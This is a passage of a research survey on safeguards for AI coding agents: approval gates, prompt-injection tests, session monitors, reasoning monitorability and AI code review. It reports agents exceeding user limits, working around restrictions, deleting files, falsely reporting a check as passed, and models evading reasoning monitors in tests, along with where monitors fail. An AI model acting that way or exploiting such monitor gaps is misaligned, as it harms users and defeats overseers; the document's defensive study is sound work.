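OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that reads much more than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's visible messages, relevant commands and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it seldom does. In the online shop example, the agent would have had to ask before running the migration, and the reviewer could then have found the live database's address in the output from the settings file. This access also exposes the reviewer to injected text and the agent's arguments, which Anthropic's design keeps out.

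In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people dealt with three requests instead of 720.

The reviewer examined 7.2% of the actions, and OpenAI relied on the sandbox for the rest. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, and neither does the approval rate. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This implies a false alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were right to approve them, but the evidence on approval fatigue gives some reason to doubt that they always were.

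OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injections, and 90.2% when OpenAI added attacks that deleted or altered data. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny.

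The 90.3% is hard to compare with the 83% recall of Anthropic's classifier because the two test sets have little in common. Anthropic's came from real sessions in which an agent was trying to help, and actions designed to be dangerous are probably easier to recognise. On Anthropic's synthetic set of 1,000 attempts to send data outside the company, the same classifier caught 94.3%.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
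|---|---|---|
| Actions the model doesn't check | Read-only actions, most edits inside the project, whatever a narrow rule allows | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| What the model reads | User's messages, agent's commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, commands and their results |
| How it decides | A fast verdict, then reasoning if the verdict is to block | One review by an agent that can look things up |
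| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and the company doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. It also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review also protects only the people who use it. In July 2026, some users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this had mostly happened with both the sandbox and Auto-review switched off (quoted in Willison, 2026).

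### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches, each with a clear goal and deliberately unclear limits. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with an answer key. Of the actions that exceeded what the key allowed, 81.0% ran.

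One cause was that edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, were exempt from the classifier's review. Agents often changed a system's records by editing a file when the usual command wasn't available. This was especially common when they were deleting stored files, where the miss rate reached 92.9%. Many real systems keep such records outside the project folder, so this route may be less common in practice than in the test.

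Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far. Together, the two miss rates imply that about 64% of the out-of-scope actions reached it:

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.703 \approx 0.81$$

Of every 100 out-of-scope actions, about 36 never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. The classifier approved 45 of the other 64.

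The false alarms are more troubling, because the classifier blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions and 29.7% of the forbidden ones. On these tasks, it did no better than blocking 30% of actions at random.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate describes the classifier alone, so the comparable figure is 70.3%, not 81%. The rest of the gap comes from the kind of action in each test. A person had already recognised Anthropic's 52 actions as wrong, and many of them, such as force pushes and deletions of infrastructure, look dangerous in themselves. In the stress test, the command was often ordinary and the user's request seemed to cover it, but the action was wrong because of a limit that the user hadn't mentioned.

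Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation directly in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They reran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, an open-source agent. Of the out-of-scope actions that reached the checker, Claude Code missed 13 of 24, Codex 78 of 84 and Qwen Code 28 of 35. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

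The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which a change in the classifier's strictness could not have achieved. (Claude Code's 67% differs from the 13 misses in 24 because the checker is inconsistent. On three occasions it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. That much variation also makes it impossible to say whether auto mode has improved since April.)

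The gates did make some mistakes in the original test. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, and its example of an agent guessing which job to cancel closely resembles these tasks. A classifier that followed this instruction consistently would have blocked more of the guesses, including many correct ones, because nothing it could read distinguished correct guesses from wrong ones. It would be better for the agent to ask the user to clarify such a request, but auto mode encourages it to keep working instead.

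A stronger checker model didn't solve the problem. Codex missed 77 of its 84 actions with its usual checker and 82 with a larger one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models better recognised both risk and the user's intentions, but a model can't recognise an intention that nobody has expressed. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

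The study also helps to explain Anthropic's finding that tool results made its classifier worse. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same actions, using a common procedure. Without stated limits, adding tool results changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. With stated limits, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Tool results can show who owns a job, but this helps a checker only if it has been told that ownership matters. Tool results helped most with job cancellations, where the command contains only a number. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. A checker therefore sometimes needs the tool results that Anthropic withholds to guard against prompt injection.

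Anthropic's classifier tends to recognise that an action is dangerous but wrongly infer that the user agreed to it. Codex's reviewer made a different mistake and sometimes approved actions that it had recognised as unauthorised. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Once the limits were stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

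Stating the limits helped most when the agents themselves received them. Agents that restarted the tasks with the fuller requests proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers had taken the limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Users will forget some, and the study didn't test what happens then.

### Resistance to prompt injection

A prompt injection is a deliberate attack, unlike a user's accidentally vague request. For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both gates against such attacks. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which a web page or other tool result contained hostile instructions, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

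| Agent | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The top row is very weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it and left the gate almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks left to stop, and it prevented about 69% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. We therefore can't tell which company has the better gate from this test, despite the large difference between the agents.

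Some features of the test may have affected the scores. The testers had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. They also used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, so even with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones.

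According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later in August that an attack got past auto mode 80% of the time.

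## Reading whole sessions and raising alerts

An approval gate checks one action at a time, so it can't catch a problem that only shows up across several actions. A session monitor reads the longer record, so it can compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and the agent's reports with what happened.

An agent drifts from its task gradually, through edits that each look reasonable. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, which describes the company's monitoring software for coding agents, gives the example of an agent asked to fix a login bug. The agent starts on a fix, then restructures neighbouring code, rewrites the tests and says that everything works. Anthropic's gate would let most of these edits through unchecked because they stay inside the project.

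An agent can also claim to have finished something it hasn't. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's Codex had to speed up an experiment and then confirm that it could still reach an outside service. Codex reported that the check had passed, but the checking code also accepted stored responses, so a pass didn't show that any request had reached the service. A gate only blocks actions, so it can't stop a false report like this.

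Sometimes a series of individually harmless steps causes harm. Suppose an agent at the online shop copies some customer records into a file to test its query. An hour later it saves everything in the folder to the repository. The next day, the user asks it to give an outside contractor access to the repository, and it does. The first two steps are routine and the user requested the third, but the contractor can now read the customers' addresses.

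### From the recording to a person

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, described in March 2026 how the company monitors the coding agents its staff use. Software records each session, and a model reads the record and rates the severity of anything that looks wrong. At the time, the model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

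The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups, which may also lack the standard safeguards, so the missing 0.1% could be riskier than the traffic the system covered.

Half an hour is a quick response to an alert for a person, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. The person can therefore often limit the damage but not prevent it.

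The monitor mostly found overeager agents that worked around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage and no sign that the agents had goals beyond the task. In one session, an agent received hundreds of identical messages asking for the time and eventually replied with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to a serious attempt at prompt injection, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop. A checker that saw only the reply would have missed the repeated messages that led to it.

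The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and more. This is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI also has several models, including older ones, read each session, which offers some protection if a model is too lenient when reviewing similar models.

By October the system had become more elaborate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity instead of its text. The next three are a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond, ideally before an incident escalates.

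### Blocking and trailing monitors

Apollo's Watcher combines an approval gate with a session monitor. If a single action could cause irreversible harm, a "blocking monitor" has to clear it first. A "trailing monitor" reads the session in the background for problems that emerge over time, while the agent keeps working.

The blocking monitor works in stages, as Anthropic's gate does. Written rules settle the obvious cases. A small, fast model then reviews the remaining actions along with the user's last message. If it can't confidently approve an action, a larger model reads more of the session and the user's recent decisions, and refers the action to the user if it still looks risky. Most safe actions clear the first two stages in under two seconds.

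The trailing monitor periodically reads a stretch of the session and scores it from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of failure. Apollo Research chose these nine because they were the most common in its own coding sessions. They include claiming to be finished too early, ignoring the user's corrections, doing more than the user asked, inventing commands, and repeating an attempt that has already failed several times. In the login example, the session might score 7 for overreach and 6 for premature completion.

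When a score passes a user-set threshold, Watcher can add a note to the agent's context, for example that the user asked for a bug fix and the agent is now restructuring something else. Apollo says that agents generally follow these notes, though less reliably once they have committed to the wrong path. A false alarm takes up none of the user's time, so the threshold can be fairly low, but a mistaken note could turn an agent away from a correct solution. Apollo's description gives no recall or false alarm rate for any of the nine scores.

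### What the agent's reasoning adds

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its gate, but OpenAI's session monitor reads all of the agent's reasoning, which can show why the agent took an action. At the online shop, the migration command is the same whether the agent believed the database was a test copy or knew it was live and ran the command anyway. The first is an honest mistake and the second is overreach, and the developer would want to fix them differently.

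OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests, across 24 simulated environments, of how much it helps a monitor to read an agent's reasoning. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, read the agent's reasoning alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or everything. The scores counted both the problems it caught and the harmless cases it cleared, so it could not do well by flagging everything. The monitor did substantially better with access to the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone, and it generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

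The errors in these tests show how reasoning can mislead a monitor. In many of the false alarms that OpenAI inspected in one test, the model's reasoning appeared to use a planted hint, but the grader judged that the final answer was unaffected. In another test, the monitor sometimes passed models that tried something they shouldn't have and then admitted it, although the grader still counted this as misconduct. OpenAI blames much of this on mismatched grading and has dropped both tests for now. But a monitor of real sessions also has to decide whether to raise an alert about something an agent considered but didn't do.

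A monitor may also accept a bad justification. Apollo found that Claude models can trust their own reasoning too much when acting as monitors, while GPT models tend to be too suspicious.

The larger worry is that an agent's reasoning may stop reflecting what it is doing. GPT-5.4 Thinking had little control over its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to follow a rule there, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. The evidence on newer models is less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had said that similar findings about GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they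 show what the model can do more than what it tends to do.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models control the reasoning they do write. Better basic training and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. But if the trend holds, a monitor that relies on agents' reasoning could lose recall with each new generation of agents, even if the monitor stays the same.

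### How well monitors read a session

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a three-task benchmark that measures whether a monitor can find the decisions a user would want to know about.

- **SpecGAP.** The researchers deleted several requirements from a project's written specification. The monitor reads the code and what remains of the specification, and has to find the behaviour that the specification no longer settles. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking.
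- **SilentSwap.** The specification is complete, but the researchers made five changes to the code that contradict it and still pass the existing tests. The monitor has to find all five.
- **FeedbackTrace.** The researchers took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

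Only FeedbackTrace involves reading a session. The other two are closer to code review, but they are useful for comparison because the monitor can check the work against a written specification.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model worked first from the raw material and then from a version that ordinary software had organised without using a model. For a session, the software links each user request to the agent's actions and responses, groups these by task, and labels each item so that the monitor can cite it. The researchers call the result an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the eight models.

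| Task | Finding the evidence, raw | Finding the evidence, organised | Identifying the decision or change, raw | Identifying the decision or change, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Organising the material helped the models find evidence more than it helped them understand it. On FeedbackTrace, three models that worked from the organised material failed on more than half of the 100 sessions, although they had all the relevant evidence in every failure.

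In the main test, the monitors were told that every session contained a decision worth raising. A monitor in real use doesn't have that information, so the researchers also tested three models on 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 50 that didn't.

| Monitor | Recall, raw | False alarms, raw | Recall, organised | False alarms, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
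| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

On raw sessions, all three models were close to guessing. Luna flagged nearly everything, and with only 50 sessions in each group, the ten-point gaps for the other two could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 did clearly better with the organised version, but still missed almost half of the sessions that warranted an alert.

The same models did better when they had a specification. On SilentSwap, Kimi K3 had 86% recall and a 38% false alarm rate with the raw code, and 88% recall and a 22% false alarm rate with the organised version. Yang and colleagues found that approval gates also made far fewer errors when the user's request stated its limits. In FeedbackTrace, the standard is whatever one particular user objected to, which even a careful human colleague would not always guess. The FeedbackTrace scores are therefore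 weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss a deleted database.

Monitors did worse on longer sessions. Working from raw sessions, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Organising the sessions raised the latter figure to 53%. Length may not fully explain the drop, since a long session also contains more wrong passages to cite and may involve subtler decisions. The median session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest session had about 327,000. An agent that works for many hours can produce far more than that.

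The researchers also connected their tool to Codex and had the agent review its own work before reporting it. In five test cases, the agent disclosed problems that it had left out or raised too late without the tool. One was the stored response described above. In another, Codex found that some of its extra training examples came from the data reserved for evaluation, and it no longer recommended the apparent improvement. The researchers ran each case once with the tool and once without, so the tests show that such a review can work but not how often.

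### The alert load

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a month, and 100 of them contain a serious problem. A monitor with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

If $p$ is the share of sessions with a serious problem, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

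When problems are this rare, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate $f$ would have to fall to about $pr$, or 0.0009%, which is one false alarm in roughly 110,000 harmless sessions.

Suppose that a person needs 20 minutes to read a flagged session and decide what to do. The alerts would then take about 3,400 hours a month. An average of 14 arrive each hour, so five people on duty around the clock could only just keep up. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer to read than others, about half would wait more than 30 minutes with five people on duty, and about 6% would with six. Keeping six people on duty day and night requires a staff of about 30.

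These people would see one real problem for every 112 alerts. If they missed 30% of them, as searchers did in the low-prevalence experiment when targets were about this rare, they would dismiss 27 of the 90 real alerts, and the company would catch 63 of its 100 problems. This is only a rough estimate, because reading a session differs from searching an image, but the whole system's recall would clearly be lower than the monitor's 90%.

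A second, slower check can remove most of the false alarms first. The slower stage of Anthropic's gate, which checks single actions, upholds about 89% of correct flags and 5% of incorrect ones. If a second model did as well on whole sessions, 80 real alerts and 500 false ones would remain. Severity ratings can then be used to choose which of these a person reads immediately. Suppose 72 of the real alerts and 50 of the false ones get the top rating.

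| What people read | Real problems | False alarms | Precision | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,363 |
| Alerts that the second check upholds | 80 | 500 | 14% | 193 |
| Upheld alerts with the top severity rating | 72 | 50 | 59% | 41 |

The top-rated alerts come to about four a day, which a small on-call team could read within half an hour. The other 458 alerts, eight of them real, can wait for office hours. Rating a real case too low therefore delays it, but the case is lost if the second check wrongly dismisses it. This is a reason to have the second check let more alerts through and leave more of the sorting to the severity ratings.

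Checking a session more often can also produce more false alarms. The 0.1% rate above applies to a whole session. If errors were independent, a trailing monitor that read each session 20 times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, would raise at least one false alarm in about 2% of harmless sessions, or 200,000 sessions a month.

A vague definition of a problem would produce even more false alarms. A monitor looking for any decision a user might want to check would wrongly flag about 1.6 million sessions at the 16% false alarm rate that GLM-5.3 achieved on organised sessions. No central team could read that many, so these alerts have to go to the agent or its user, as Watcher's do. A central team can respond only to a narrow set of serious harms.

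### The cost of reading everything

In discussing how long developers wait for Watcher's checks, Apollo says the total overhead is typically 1–5%. A trailing monitor runs in the background, so it adds no waiting, but it still uses computing power.

That cost can be small next to the agent's own, because an agent goes back over its growing record at every step, while a monitor can read the record once at the end. If each of $n$ steps adds the same amount of text, the monitor reads this fraction of what the agent reads:

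$$\frac{n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

For a session of 100 steps, the monitor costs about 2% as much as the agent. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has just processed, which lowers the agent's cost but not the monitor's. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the monitor costs about 17% as much as the agent. Each additional monitor adds the same amount, as does each extra reading of the full session while the agent is still working.

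The sessions in FeedbackTrace average about 54,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading 10 million such sessions once would cost about $540,000 a month, or five cents a session. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, having them read every alert would add about $340,000. The second check would cut that to about $19,000. It would cost about $5,000, even if it used ten times as much computing power per session, because it reads 10,090 sessions instead of 10 million.

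## AI review of code changes

An AI code reviewer comments on a pull request beside the relevant lines, and the author can then fix the code, dispute the comments or ignore them.

### From the changed lines to the whole codebase

The simplest reviewer calls a model once to read only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early model for criticising code, influenced the company's later methods but handled simpler tasks and did not suit everyday use.

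A model that reads only the diff can't tell how the change affects the rest of the code. At the online shop, the refunds page might also use the rewritten query, and the diff wouldn't show it. The model also raises false alarms that it could rule out by reading another file. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, describes in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) how it first gave a model a diff and a rough prompt. The model made several unhelpful comments, such as advising Cloudflare to add error handling to functions that already had it.

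OpenAI lets its reviewer search the whole repository and run code. In December 2025 Trębacz reported that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access. Changing the reviewer's instructions only trades recall against precision, but access to the repository can improve both because the model has more evidence. For example, it can read the code that calls a changed function to confirm or rule out a suspected problem. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

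Agents use this access mostly to read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, logged the steps of ten models as they reviewed pull requests. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Review length varied by model, with a median of 17 steps for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Claude Opus 5.

Some AI review systems filter their comments before posting them. At the software company Atlassian, a language model drafts comments from the diff, the pull request's description and the original task. A separate model then ranks the drafts to select which ones to post.

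### When a comment is worth making

Every comment takes up a developer's time, so a reviewer needs a rule for when to stay silent. OpenAI wants comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{wrong}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the trouble the developer avoids if the comment is right, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the effort of checking whether it is right, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage done by a wrong comment.

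Suppose the reviewer at the online shop notices that the new query leaves out unshipped orders. It doesn't know what the shop wants, and puts the chance of a bug at 30%. If there is a bug, catching it now saves 300 minutes of repairs and customer calls. Checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 20 in needless edits and lost trust. The comment is worth

$$0.3 \times 300 - 10 - 0.7 \times 20 = 66 \text{ minutes}$$

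The reviewer should post the comment, even though it is probably wrong. Now suppose the reviewer is also 95% sure it has found a spelling mistake in a note inside the code. Correcting the mistake saves one minute and checking takes two, so this second comment is worth $0.95 - 2 - 0.05 \times 20$, or about minus two minutes.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment pays:

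$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

For the missing orders, this is 30/320, or about 9%. For a bug that would waste only 30 minutes, it is 60%. For the spelling mistake, it is above 100%, so even certainty would not justify the comment. A reviewer that applied one confidence threshold to everything would therefore suppress some valuable warnings and post some worthless ones.

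The harm from a false alarm is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on the comments that came before. A developer who has read nine wrong comments may not read the tenth. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would keep reading the comments. When it trains models to write code, however, it tolerates false alarms from its automated checks in order to catch as many mistakes as possible.

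### Comments that developers act on

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On human-written pull requests, 53% of its comments led to a change.

The 36% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other pull requests contained bugs. The seven-point gap between the last two figures could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or that people who hand a whole task to an agent are less willing to return to it. Trębacz acknowledges that the two groups of pull requests differ, but concludes that the reviewer is about equally effective on both.

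The share of comments that developers act on doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer catches. Developers sometimes rename a variable just to satisfy the reviewer, and they can follow a mistaken suggestion or dismiss a correct one. The rate also leaves out every bug that the reviewer didn't mention. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments, developers act on 46, and 20 of those changes fix real bugs. If the code contained another 60 bugs, the reviewer's recall was 25%. If it contained another 20, recall was 50%, but the rate is 46% in both cases. OpenAI also says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, which would be better evidence, but it gives no figures.

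OpenAI tested recall more directly by collecting issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex then reviewed the same code with different reasoning budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. One possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code.

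These figures probably overstate the reviewer's recall, because an AI reviewer had already found every issue in the test. The test also provides no way to check whether any new issues the reviewer raises are real.

### Specialised reviewers at Cloudflare

Cloudflare replaced its single prompt with up to seven reviewers that read a change at the same time. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that its coding agents rely on. Each reviewer's instructions say what to flag and what to leave alone. The security reviewer, for example, ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the instructions about what to leave alone more useful than those about what to flag, because without them developers received a stream of speculative warnings.

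A coordinator, which runs on a stronger model, merges duplicate findings and drops trivial ones. It can check doubtful findings against the source code, and then it posts a single review. The review blocks a change if it includes a critical finding, which is a fault that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. A single warning doesn't block it. An engineer in a hurry can force an approval by writing "break glass".

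A change of ten lines or fewer gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-related files, gets the full set of reviewers. The system skips most machine-generated files but reviews database migrations, so it would have read the migration script at the online shop.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests). The median review took under four minutes. Reviews cost $1.19 on average, or about $3.25 per merge request, because authors often push fixes that need another review. The reviewers raised only about 1.2 findings per review.

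Engineers overrode the AI reviewers 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. This low rate may overstate the system's accuracy, because most merge requests were never blocked. The reviewers reported 7,425 critical findings. If each had blocked a different merge request, and engineers had overridden only blocked ones, they would have overridden about 4% of the blocks. The true share is probably higher, because one merge request can have several critical findings and repeat reviews report unfixed ones again. Overrides may also undercount mistaken blocks, because engineers may comply with one when that is quicker than disputing it. Cloudflare gives no recall or precision for the system.

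### How many known bugs reviewers find

To measure recall, researchers need code changes with bugs that someone has already confirmed. *Lights-off?* collected 1,000 of these from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge, while in the rest the bug surfaced after the merge. To find the second group, the researchers traced later bug fixes back to the pull request that had last changed the repaired lines, then used a model to discard doubtful matches. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

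Each agent reviewed the change without being told that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. The best, Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the pre-merge bugs and 64.2% of the post-merge bugs among its top five findings, at about $3 a review. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The post-merge figure is the more informative one for a team that already has human reviewers, since those bugs had got past them. The study also reports that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but this follows mostly from how the researchers built the test. People "found" half of the bugs by definition, and the agent found 64.2% of the rest:

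$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.642 = 0.821$$

Bugs that nobody has ever noticed are missing from both halves, so the real share is unknown.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower recall. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They then used a model to remove bugs it classified as impossible for a reviewer to infer from the code, which should have made the test easier. The best system they tested still found about a third of the remaining 174 bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%.

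The choice of models and bugs seems to explain much of the gap. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models and used only bugs that remained in the code after the merge. GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both evaluations, found 33.7% of the bugs in one and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs in the other, although the set-ups differ enough that the close agreement is partly luck.

Other benchmarks treat human reviewers' comments as the correct answers. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), systems including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review found about 40% of the issues people had raised. A low score is hard to interpret because human comments include matters of taste and leave out faults the reviewers missed.

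| Where the known bugs came from | Source | Reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that people raised and fixed before the merge | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| Faults that surfaced after the merge | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| SWE-bench faults, traced to their origin | Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | About 33% |
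| Issues in human review comments | *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Several agents | About 40% |

Testing reviewers on artificial bugs avoids the search for real ones, but it can make the reviewers look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers on code that describes computer chips, found that testing with artificial bugs hid the reviewers' misses.

Public projects may also be easier to review than private ones. *Lights-off?* tested four models on 800 bugs from two large company repositories, and performance was up to 25.5% lower than on open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the company bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project, or how the code behaves when it runs.

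AI reviewers often find the right file but miss the bug in it. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the author's description of the change misled them. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what the description and a code comment said it should, but every model endorsed it. The models also did worse on large changes and on pull requests meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke.

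### How many of their comments are right

Precision is harder to measure on real code, because a comment that matches no known bug may describe an unrecorded one. *Lights-off?* doesn't report precision. Pereira and colleagues had models judge whether each comment was useful, but their ratings were a poor guide to recall. The models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, although the tool found few of the known bugs.

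Martian, a company that ranks AI code reviewers, counts a comment as correct if it matches a change the developer made after the review, according to Greptile, one of the ranked reviewers. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit led this ranking in early 2026 with a precision of about 49%, and that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's own AI reviewer as incorrect. These figures are not comparable, because a comment that a developer ignores lowers the first but doesn't affect the second unless the developer marks it as incorrect.

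Agreement between vendors' benchmarks can also mislead. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that tests by Greptile, Augment and Martian all descend from the same 50 pull requests. (Qodo sells a reviewer too.)

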